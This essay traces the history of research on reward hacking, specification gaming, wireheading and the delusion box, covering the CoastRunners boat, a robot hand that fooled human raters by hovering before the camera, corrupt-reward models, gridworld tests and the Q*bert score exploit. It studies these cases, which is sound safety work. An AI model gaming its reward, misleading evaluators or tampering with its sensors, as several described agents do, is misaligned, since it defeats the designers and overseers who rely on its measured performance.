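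On the other hand, people can notice a burning boat going the wrong way without a theory. Randløv and Alstrøm noticed their circling cyclist, explained it and published it 13 years before the delusion box existed. The post's explanation doesn't depend on wireheading either. It uses neither that word nor "reward hacking", and the boat didn't interfere with the score counter or its own view of the game.

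Any engineer would probably have noticed the boat's behavior, but writing the paper probably gave Amodei a reason to publish the example. However, the paper's discussion of imperfect measures, which is the part relevant to the boat, draws more on economics than on theories of agents that seize their reward, so if wireheading theory influenced the anecdote, it did so indirectly. The boat is even less likely to have influenced the paper, since OpenAI had only recently started using Universe when the post came out.

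### Asking people instead

Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to avoid such failures. An agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race. It could learn from many similar games that the point of a race is to finish, although it might also learn something false, such as that driving off the road never matters much. People could also judge its behaviour as it learned, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

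Amodei and colleagues had already discussed this last idea in their section on oversight, where they suggested training a model to predict reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, developed it. Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both papers and thanked Orseau for his comments in each.

In their system, the agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person watches two video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the system puts the probability that the person prefers the first clip at

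$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted probability that the person will pick the first is 73 percent. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the predictor to give that choice a higher probability. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour provides more clips to compare.

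Agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The method worked badly when Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons only at the start of training, because the reward predictor learned only part of what mattered. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endlessly repeating volleys. DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback*, calls this reward hacking, so researchers were by then applying the term to their own results. The volleys are also evidence against reward pretraining, which likewise stops updating the reward function once the agent starts acting. Amodei and colleagues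 had warned that this might create new weaknesses.

### The hovering hand

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017) gives a first-hand account of a more deceptive failure, in which the simulated robot hovered its hand between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the people judging the clips to estimate depth. Krakovna and colleagues cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues as the source, but the paper's main text does not mention this failure.

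The trick worked because the evaluators saw the scene from a single camera, which shows an object's direction much better than its distance. If the object is 2 metres from the camera and the hand stops 20 centimetres in front of it, the hand looks only about 11 percent larger than it would at the object. That difference is easy to miss in a short clip.

The robot could learn this without understanding cameras or people. Its hand only had to cover the object by chance in a clip that someone preferred. The predictor would then give more reward to similar positions, and the robot would adopt them more often.

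Whether this was gaming or a simple delusion box depends on what counts as tampering with an input. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input to its reward function if it changes the relationship between that input and the relevant facts beyond the range the designer intended. Putting a picture in front of the camera counts, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They equate this problem with Ring and Orseau's delusion box and also class it as a special kind of gaming, so the same behaviour can be both.

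The hand seems to pass this test. The relevant fact was whether the robot was holding the object, and the hand's position kept the video from showing that it wasn't. The designers presumably expected some blocked views, since a hand reaching for an object often passes in front of it, but they can hardly have intended the robot to earn its reward by keeping its hand there.

It can be called plain gaming because the robot did not alter the camera, the software or the evaluators' standards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study of chatbots that mislead people to get good ratings, calls this behaviour "feedback gaming". It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changing what a person wants, but says the mathematics allows either description. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) lists the hand and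 the boat together as examples of reward hacking, which avoids the question.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) could support either answer. It cites Ring and Orseau for agents that tamper with the observations a reward model uses. But it counts an agent as gaming the model if the agent arranges its surroundings so that its observations fool the model, which is close to what the hand did to the evaluators.

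The fix suggests that the robot case resembles the delusion box. Telling the evaluators to prefer clips in which the robot really held the object would not have helped, because they were already trying to do that and could not see the difference. The white lines gave them better information, whereas a better scoring rule would have been enough for the boat.

The robot's delusion box was very limited, however. Ring and Orseau's agent could show itself anything, whereas the robot had only one illusion, which a few lines spoiled. Their agent also distorted its own observations and so could lose useful information about the world, while the robot misled someone else. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less to lose by corrupting its reward function's input when the two use different observations, so its incentive to tamper is stronger.

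A year earlier, Amodei and colleagues had hoped for simulated worlds in which delusion boxes arose naturally. The hand came close to being a delusion box, in an experiment that Amodei and Christiano were running for a different purpose. Their post on the experiment does not mention the delusion box.

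## How were the boat race and the delusion box modelled as one problem?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) modelled the boat race and the delusion box as one problem, a corrupt-reward Markov decision process (MDP). In this model, every situation has two rewards, the one the agent observes and the one it should have received, and the reason they differ is left open. The model covers the boat race completely but the delusion box only in part. Later that year, some of the same researchers built small test worlds that included a boat race and a simple delusion box, and ordinary learning algorithms exploited both.

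### A true reward and a corrupted one

The model has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. Each state $s$ also has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects what the designer wanted. A corruption function $C$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

In most states $C_s$ leaves the true reward $\dot R$ unchanged. The agent observes only $\hat R$, but the designer judges the agent by its total true reward.

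Everitt and colleagues give four examples. The first, the CoastRunners boat, is the only real incident, and OpenAI had described it five months earlier. The second is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The third is wireheading, covered in a single sentence about an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel. The fourth is a robot that learns by watching its supervisor and misreads what the supervisor does in one state.

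The corruption function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is. In the boat race, the true reward might depend on the boat's final position, and the corruption function raises the observed reward in the lagoon. Wireheading is a set of states in which the observed reward is far from the true reward.

"Corruption" is an odd word for what happened to the boat, since the game counted its points correctly. But the model represents only that the reward in the lagoon was too high, not whether a bad rule, a faulty sensor or the agent itself was responsible. By design, it therefore does not distinguish gaming from tampering. Everitt and colleagues say earlier work had mainly dealt with wireheading. They name "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a notable exception, because it argued that much less capable systems would have the same problem.

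The delusion box is harder to fit into the model. The model can represent a cleaning robot that programs its box to change the reward to 1 and leave the photograph alone. But if the box also replaces the photograph, the robot may no longer know what state it is in, and the model requires that it always does. The corruption function is also fixed in the model, while Ring and Orseau's agent can reprogram its box at every step. Everitt and colleagues leave both problems open, and mention an agent that builds a delusion box around itself as an example of a changing corruption function.

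### Two houses that look the same

The first result is that an agent can't reliably do well if there are no limits on how its reward can be corrupted. Regret measures failure as how much less true reward the agent collects than it could have if it had known the truth from the start.

Suppose a robot can move freely between three rooms, and that it might be in either of two houses:

| Room | Observed reward in both houses | True reward in house A | True reward in house B |
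|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both houses, so it will behave the same way in both. In every room, the two true rewards add up to 1, so over 100 steps the robot's true totals in the two houses add up to 100, whatever it does. A robot that knew which house it was in could collect 100 in either, so the two regrets also add up to 100, and at least one of them is 50 or more.

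The worst possible regret is 100, which the robot suffers if it stays in the shower in house A. So no strategy can guarantee a regret of less than half the worst possible. Everitt and colleagues prove this in general for any policy $\pi$ and class of environments $\mathcal M$:

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi')$$

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The proof works only if the class contains every possible reward function and corruption function. A robot that moves randomly between the three rooms has an expected regret of 50 in either house, so no cleverer robot can have a lower worst-case regret.

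Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the observed reward carries no information about the true reward if there is no limit on how it may have been corrupted. They conclude that designers need to state how they think the two are related.

### Treating the reward as evidence

The next assumptions make the problem much easier. Some states are safe, such as the laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, and at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. Many of the risky states also have high true rewards. For instance, at least half of them might be worth 0.5 or more.

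An ordinary reward maximiser can still fail badly, and so can an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, as in the value reinforcement learning that Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016. Suppose there are ten risky rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent settles in the room that shows 1.0. That room may really be worth 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 may be worth 1.0. Only two rooms are corrupt, but the agent gets 0.9 less at every step than it would in the best room. With $n$ risky rooms, the loss can be as high as $1 - 1/n$ per step.

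An agent that treats reward as evidence would leave the room if it knew the reward was false, but it has no way to find out. It therefore prefers whichever observed value seems most likely to indicate a high true reward, and in the worst case that value is false.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such agents would fail. If swapped rooms are rare, settling in the room that shows 1.0 is a sensible gamble. But the result does show how much the 2016 paper relies on the assumption that the signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. That assumption fails for the shower robot, which corrupts its signal by accident, and for the boat, whose signal is inaccurate even though the boat interferes with nothing. A theory that covers such cases therefore needs more than a rule against deliberate corruption.

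### Asking from another room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of the shower only by standing in it, where the sensor doesn't work, so it never gets evidence that the reading is false. One way to avoid this is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ may learn the reward of some other state $s'$.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt:

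| Agent | What it observes in state 1 | What it observes in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | The states are worth (0, 1) | The states are worth (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), because both of its observations would then be false. The decoupled agent has seen the same pair of values from both states. Any other pair would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can be certain that the pair it has seen is the true one.

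In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. If up to two states may be corrupt, for example, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three will be correct. The agent's average regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

The long run may be very long. Everitt and colleagues prove only that the expected learning time is at most

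$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

steps, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $D$ is the expected length of the longest journey between two states by the quickest route. For an open grid of 5 by 5 tiles with five actions, this comes to about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps. The limit is so high because the proof lets the agent wander at random until it has seen everything. An agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer steps.

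Everitt and colleagues also use the theorem to compare ways of teaching an agent. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere, so it can check them against one another. A person in the laboratory can judge situations that happened elsewhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable because it mainly tells the agent about states the supervisor can soon reach from the current one.

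Researchers had been arguing at conferences about this last method, in which an agent infers its goal from a supervisor's actions. Some thought such an agent has no reason to corrupt the evidence, while others thought it as vulnerable as any reward maximiser. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with two rooms in which the agent, whenever it is in room 2, sees the supervisor trying to stay there. Either the supervisor likes room 2, or the agent misperceives the supervisor's actions in that room. The movements the agent goes on to see are equally likely under both explanations, so watching longer won't help it decide between them. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it will stay in room 2 forever, even if the supervisor prefers room 1. Everitt and colleagues add that such a trap is harder to construct than one for an ordinary reward maximiser.

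The guarantee for decoupled feedback assumes that errors in the reward come from where the agent is, not from what it asks about. This is true of the shower, since the robot can go to the kitchen and ask someone whether showering is useful. It isn't true of the boat, because the game's scoring rule itself was at fault. An agent that used the rule to evaluate the lagoon from the starting line would get the same misleading result as it got in the lagoon. Asking a person would help, but only because the person would use a better standard. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken human judgements probably need different assumptions. Their model treats a bad rule and a bad sensor alike, but the difference matters when they look for a solution.

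### Choosing at random among good options

Their other remedy, quantilisation, works with ordinary rewards. Jessica Taylor had proposed it in 2016. The agent chooses at random among options that are good enough, instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random, and stays there.

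Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and true rewards are spread so that at least 32 states reach a threshold of 0.968. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise gets at least 0.968 per step. It can therefore expect a true reward of at least 0.94. A higher threshold would make the good states better but reduce their number, which would make the corrupt state a likelier choice. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the average regret per step is then at most

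$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt.

Randomness helps because a maximiser heads for the states where corruption has raised the reward. But adding random moves to an ordinary algorithm isn't enough, because if nine out of ten actions lead to the shower, an agent that acts at random will usually end up there too.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can stay in a good state and keep earning reward there, which a racing boat can't do. For such tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a version of the agent that chooses among ways of behaving that earn their reward in different places. They say this version is unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is often weak.

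They still think that quantilisation might have helped the boat. They say that circling earned only about 20 percent more than a winning strategy, so the agent could give up about that much reward and choose among many ways of winning. This slightly misreads OpenAI's figure, which compared the boat with the average human player. They could use a number from a real accident to estimate how well their remedy would work for the boat, but they had no number for wireheading. They suggest that a hijacked signal would probably give far more reward than doing the intended task, but that few ways of behaving would lead to it, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate series of actions.

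They also ran a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The ordinary version usually takes the best-looking action, while the "softmax" version chooses at random but favours actions that look better. These are the average true rewards from 100 runs of a million steps:

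| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in every case, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser's observed reward was similar, but its true reward was much higher, especially with more goal tiles. Runs varied widely because the quantiliser settled on either a goal tile or the corrupt one. With four goal tiles, it should still pick the corrupt tile in about a fifth of runs.

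The results for a single goal tile are puzzling, because all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so admit exactly the same tiles. A quantiliser that chooses evenly among them should average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four tiles are reasonably close to these averages, but with one tile the higher thresholds did far worse than chance can explain, and Everitt and colleagues don't give a reason. Their shorter conference version includes only the results for four goal tiles, which are the most favourable to the quantiliser. The simulation also doesn't test the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem requires many good states and most tiles give a reward of just 0.1.

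*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) continued this work by showing that an agent can find the corrupt states if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", which means roughly that false rewards stand out from those nearby. The paper's algorithm learned the optimal policy in two simple gridworlds.

### A boat on a grid and a bucket

In November 2017, a DeepMind team led by Jan Leike published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of nine test worlds. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent receives a reward, but the team judges it by a separate performance function that the agent never sees. The reward and the performance function play much the same roles as the observed and true rewards, respectively, in the corrupt-reward MDP.

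The boat-race grid is a small circular track with arrows on some of its tiles. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, but its performance depends on how far it travels clockwise around the track. It can cheat by stepping off an arrow tile and back on. This earns 3 points every two steps, or 150 in an episode of 100 steps, before the suite's usual penalty of 1 point a step.

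The paper credits this problem to Clark and Amodei's post about CoastRunners. It also cites Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem and explains that the reward isn't potential-based. A potential-based reward would take the points back whenever the agent stepped off the tile in the wrong direction.

In the original game, the CoastRunners boat scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the course. But on the grid, stepping back and forth earns the same reward as driving around the track, so an ideal reward maximiser would have no preference. If an algorithm learns to cheat on the grid, the reason must lie in how it learns. Perhaps a two-step habit is easier to find than a full lap.

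In the tomato-watering grid, the agent waters plants by walking over them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward depends on how many plants look watered, while its performance is the number that really are. In one cell, the agent wears a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered to it. After 23 steps there, about half of the plants that were wet when it entered will have dried out, but the agent still receives the maximum reward.

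The team developed this world from a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord. They cite Ring and Orseau and call the problem "the *delusion box problem*". But they overstate Ring and Orseau's result when they say it showed every reinforcement learning agent to be vulnerable, because the calculation applies only to an ideal agent that is already confident enough that a box exists. The bucket is also much more limited than Ring and Orseau's box, since it produces only one illusion and works only in one cell. However, it hides the state of the plants as well as falsifying the reward, a case the corrupt-reward MDP had left open.

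The team tested two neural-network algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly from its recent experience, while Rainbow estimates the value of each action and can learn from older experience. The team trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points. The paper plots their scores on these two grids but doesn't give the numbers. Both algorithms earned high reward but performed poorly in both worlds. They stepped back and forth instead of completing the race, and stood under the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

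This may happen less reliably than the curves suggest. The team discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable, and the paper doesn't specify which score was used to rank them. If the team ranked runs by reward, it was more likely to discard a run in which the agent watered the tomatoes than one in which the agent used the bucket. The team also had to tune the algorithms considerably before they earned high reward.

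### When the designer plants the exploit

An earlier demonstration made wireheading even easier. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis that appeared online in 2017, presents simplified versions of AIXI that run in a web browser. One of its demonstrations is a maze with a reward dispenser. Another tile in the maze changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely, about $9 \times 10^{15}$.

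The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it looks for the dispenser, but when the special tile comes within six steps, it goes straight there. After that it has no reason to do anything useful, because every action brings the maximum reward. This reward is so large that even a slight chance of the tile working is enough to attract the agent. If the intended task earned 100 points a step, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the tile worked would have an expected value of about 9,000.

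The agent heads for the tile before it has stood on it, so its model of the maze must already predict what the tile does. The demonstration therefore shows what such an agent does when it knows how to seize its reward, but not how it would learn to do so. Aslanides doesn't claim more than this. He says he designed the demonstration to illustrate that wireheading is almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do.

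The gridworlds show more about learning, because A2C and Rainbow started with no knowledge of the bucket and had to discover its effect. But the bucket was one cell in a very small world, where an agent moving at random would soon walk into it. The results can't show whether an agent would find an exploit that nobody had planted, or one that took a long and precise series of actions. They do show that neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding a false reward once it has found one. The team expected this, and says the algorithms weren't designed with such problems in mind.

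The paper also considers whether the tests are unfair. As with the two houses, the agent can't tell the bucket from an ingenious sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once, because both produce the same observations and the same reward. Only the hidden score differs. An agent that learns from reward alone can pass the test only by luck or because of a built-in bias.

The team answers that designers often get the reward wrong, and that agents should follow the spirit of their instructions. It points to possible solutions such as decoupled feedback and asking people for advice. On this view, the grids are most useful for testing remedies. A new algorithm should water the tomatoes without access to the hidden score and without anyone correcting it in that world. The team warns that even then, a test suite can reveal problems but can't rule them out.

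### From Canberra to DeepMind

Most of the people behind these projects came from the small group that had developed the theory of AIXI. In October 2016, Everitt was in Hutter's research group at the Australian National University in Canberra. Leike, who had recently completed a doctorate there, was at the University of Oxford and supervised Aslanides's thesis with Hutter.

By the following year, Orseau was working at DeepMind in London, as were Krakovna and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. The three wrote the paper on corrupt rewards with Everitt and Hutter, and they ran its simulation in Aslanides's software. By November, Leike had joined DeepMind too, and Everitt was dividing his time between the company and the university. Leike, Krakovna, Everitt, Orseau and Legg wrote the gridworlds paper with three others. They tested trained agents on a small version of the delusion box,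 which Orseau had helped to invent on paper six years earlier.

DeepMind (2017) described the gridworlds as part of a recent shift from theory towards "empirical testing", and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for it. The bucket is good evidence that the theory shaped the experiments, because an ordinary gardening task wouldn't include something that blinds the gardener. It is less clear whether Ord had Ring and Orseau's paper in mind when he suggested the bucket, but he was interested in the theory. The next report by Everitt and Hutter thanks him for the initial idea of sorting wireheading into types.

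### Sorting the real from the imagined

That report, Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, separates many of the cases that the corrupt-reward MDP had combined. It draws the agent's situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. An action is supposed to change the state of the world, but it may also change the observation, the reward function or the reward itself. At each point in the graph, Everitt and Hutter ask whether something could be wrong from the start and whether the agent could change it. They label every example "Real" or "Hypothetical":

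| What goes wrong | Real examples | Hypothetical examples |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the reward signal | Rats and people with electrodes in their brains | A computer-maintenance program edits the variable that holds its reward |
| The agent changes the reward function | None | An agent writes its own software update |
| The designer chose a bad reward function | CoastRunners and Road Runner | A reward predictor too simple to represent what people want |
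| The agent changes an observation | None | A delusion box, or a surveillance system that blacks out its cameras |
| An unaltered observation is misleading | The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object | A vacuum cleaner that looks only at clean parts of the room |

In the video game Road Runner, an agent learned to get itself killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one. In one hypothetical case, a household robot can't access its owner's secure remote control, so it threatens to break the owner's vinyl records unless it receives the maximum reward.

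Only four of the 22 examples that Everitt and Hutter label in these lists are real. The machines among them either had a badly chosen reward or misled a human judge, and none tampered with its own reward signal, reward function or sensors. The only real example of seizing the reward signal comes from brains.

The sorting also shows which problems a remedy would solve. Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent should predict what it would observe under each plan and judge those observations by its present reward function, not by the reward it would later receive. They credit Schmidhuber with perhaps the first use of this idea. The cleaning robot would then have no reason to rewrite its reward software, because its present reward function gives nothing for camera images of a dirty floor. But it would still earn more by parking in front of a clean corner or taping a picture over its lens than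 by cleaning the room. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the method does not fix badly chosen rewards and leaves the agent with a reason to corrupt its observations.

The proposed defence against those problems is to keep a person involved. An agent inside a delusion box may control everything it sees but not the feedback its supervisor sends. If the supervisor reports that things are going badly, the reward predictor will learn to assign less reward to the false picture. The agent must then do something useful or find a new illusion. This defence is only partial, and it depends on how quickly the predictor learns and on the agent not tampering with the feedback.

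Everitt and Hutter define their ideal agents as acting only through the channels the designer gave them. They warn that a practical system might use other channels, and cite the evolved circuit that accidentally became a radio as an example of a process "thinking outside the box".

They could have made more use of such accidents. They cite the collection by Lehman and colleagues for examples of badly chosen rewards, but it also includes the program that deleted the files holding the right answers. They cite Yampolskiy on wireheading, and he had written about how Eurisko changed its own standards. Either case could have been a real example in the part of their list about changing the reward function, which has only hypothetical ones.

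## What did the example lists take from the theory, and what did they give it?

The lists took little from the theory beyond some vocabulary, but they gave theorists real cases, which the theory badly lacked. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards and published a widely used list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. She later wrote that the examples had helped in trying to distinguish gaming from tampering.

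### How the lists were made

Krakovna started from lists of examples by the writer Gwern Branwen and the machine learning researchers Alex Irpan and Catherine Olsson, along with the evolutionary anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues had released the month before. She merged these into a spreadsheet with a common format and added a form for new submissions. The list began with 30 examples. By the time she reviewed the project, readers had contributed 20 more and she had spent about ten hours on the list. The total reached about 60 by April 2020. She gave much of the credit to the people who had found and summarised the examples, particularly Branwen.

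Krakovna checked submissions against the definition of specification gaming and wanted only clear hacks, so a solution that was merely poor or surprising didn't count. She admitted the category was still somewhat vague.

Lehman and colleagues aimed instead to collect surprises of every kind. They arranged their 32 anecdotes under 27 headings, 16 of which cover legitimate solutions or resemblances to biology. In one anecdote, researchers evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time. They assumed that 0% for all six feet was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Krakovna's rule excludes such cases because nothing was wrong with the solution.

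Lehman and colleagues also made their contributors co-authors, whereas Krakovna's entries were summaries that readers could follow to the original sources.

### Why fifty examples persuade more than one

Krakovna used the list partly to convince people that safety problems are hard. She found that people who hear a single example often reply that the designer could just close that loophole. The reply is less convincing after 50 examples, because somebody missed each loophole even though it looks obvious in hindsight. One user of the list recalled that before it existed, they had to make up examples in conversation without being sure that any had ever happened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made a similar argument in 2016 with only a few observed failures to support it.

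The list is good evidence that designers fail to foresee exploits, but weaker evidence that they need a general solution, because they could usually close a loophole once they had seen it. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game Pokémon Red and earned a reward for every screen unlike those it had already seen. It stayed in the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. The programmer, Peter Whidden, fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens. Such repairs don't help if the first failure does serious damage or if nobody notices it, but a list of noticed failures can't show how often that happens.

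The growth of the list from 30 examples to 60 does not show that gaming became more common. Krakovna thought the list had spread partly because it is fun to read about AI cheating, and the same appeal probably influenced what people submitted. Combining lists can also make one incident look like several. The CoastRunners boat appears in Krakovna's writing and in the 2020 and 2026 publications, but every version comes from the same OpenAI experiment.

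### "Also known as wire-heading"

Lehman and colleagues mention the theory only in their closing discussion. They list "reward hacking (also known as wire-heading)" among the problems that AI safety researchers study, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading, not a synonym for it. Everitt and Hutter's paper is about agents that forge their reward signal, and hardly any of the anecdotes resemble that. Sims's toppling towers, for example, are not a case of wireheading.

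The first version of the collection, from March 2018, may not have included this passage or mentioned wireheading at all. The same sentence cites papers from May and June of that year, so Lehman and colleagues must have written or revised at least part of it later.

Wireheading theory did not determine how "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorted its anecdotes. The paper reports that they fell roughly into four groups on review: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. The program that deleted the answer files is its closest case to tampering, but it appears in the first group along with the toppling towers.

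Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolutionary experiments could help researchers develop intuitions about incentives, and so give theories of safer reward functions a firmer basis. In their experience, practitioners get better over time at predicting what a fitness function will produce, although a new simulation can still give them comical results.

### The agent that scored nearly a million

One entry on Krakovna's list bears directly on the question of tampering. It comes from the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player completes a level by hopping between platforms to change all their colours. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used the game to test whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with newer ones. This Hutter is Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, not Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

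A neural network took the screen image as input and chose joystick moves. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the network and let each play one game. It then averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving the best ones more weight, to produce the next network. A training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

The method found two exploits. In the first, the agent stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. The agent then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could keep repeating the trick.

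In the second, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit, but the game did not move on to the next level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score at around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about it.

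This anecdote, unlike most, comes with some figures for how often the exploit occurred. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three full-length training runs on Q\*bert with their chosen settings and tested each final network on 30 games, which differed only in a short random delay at the start. The three networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so only one of them can have been exploiting the blinking platforms regularly. Even that network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, and eight games of nearly a million points each are enough to account for its average.

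### Was it tampering?

In her review, Krakovna distinguished gaming, where the designer chose the wrong reward function, from tampering, where the reward function is implemented incorrectly or is part of the environment, so the agent can affect it. She classed the boat race as gaming, because the score was a bad measure of racing, and the blinking platforms bug as tampering. She wrote that this bug gave the agent "millions of points", although the experiment's figure was just under one million.

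Her classification makes sense if the reward function is the scoring system the game's programmers intended. They presumably didn't mean the game to award points endlessly between levels, so the fault was in the code rather than the design. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't write the game; they chose its score, bugs included, as their reward. For them, the score was a badly chosen measure of how well the agent played, as it was in the boat example.

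It also matters what the bug did. A mistake in the code may have made the game keep awarding its usual bonus for finishing a level, in which case the agent exploited a faulty rule without changing it. Or the agent's moves may have overwritten part of the game's memory, including something that controlled the score. That would be much closer to tampering, and people have overwritten memory this way in Super Mario World, using button presses. Nobody can tell which happened without examining the game's code.

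The first exploit is just as hard to classify, because the accounts differ. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the agent lost a life and earned another. But Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter, say a known bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Under Krakovna's rule, the first account describes gaming, because the designers made killing an enemy too valuable, and the second describes tampering, because the code failed to do what they meant. The agent makes the same moves in both accounts, so her distinction depends on what the designers intended.

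This makes her rule a poor test of whether an agent has seized control of its reward. The rule still helps a designer decide whether to replace a badly chosen measure or keep the measure and fix faulty code.

Krakovna wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, which she considered different in kind from exploiting a bug. She did not claim that the Q\*bert agent was a wirehead, and the results support her. The agent couldn't set its score to an arbitrary value, and it usually failed to trigger the bug. The game's counter rolls over after 99,999, so the training software presumably kept the larger total, and nothing suggests that the agent interfered with that software.

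She suggested that agents had not gained such control because their possible actions were too limited. The file-deleting program fits this explanation well. Unlike an agent with only a joystick, it could run commands on the computer that graded it, and it destroyed the means of grading. The case arguably contradicts her claim that there were no real examples, although the deletion was an accident that gave the program no advantage.

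### Tampering as a kind of gaming

Krakovna and colleagues returned to these questions in a 2020 post for DeepMind that combined the examples with the theory. Her co-authors included Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who had all worked on corrupted or tampered rewards. They treated reward tampering as one of three problems within specification gaming.

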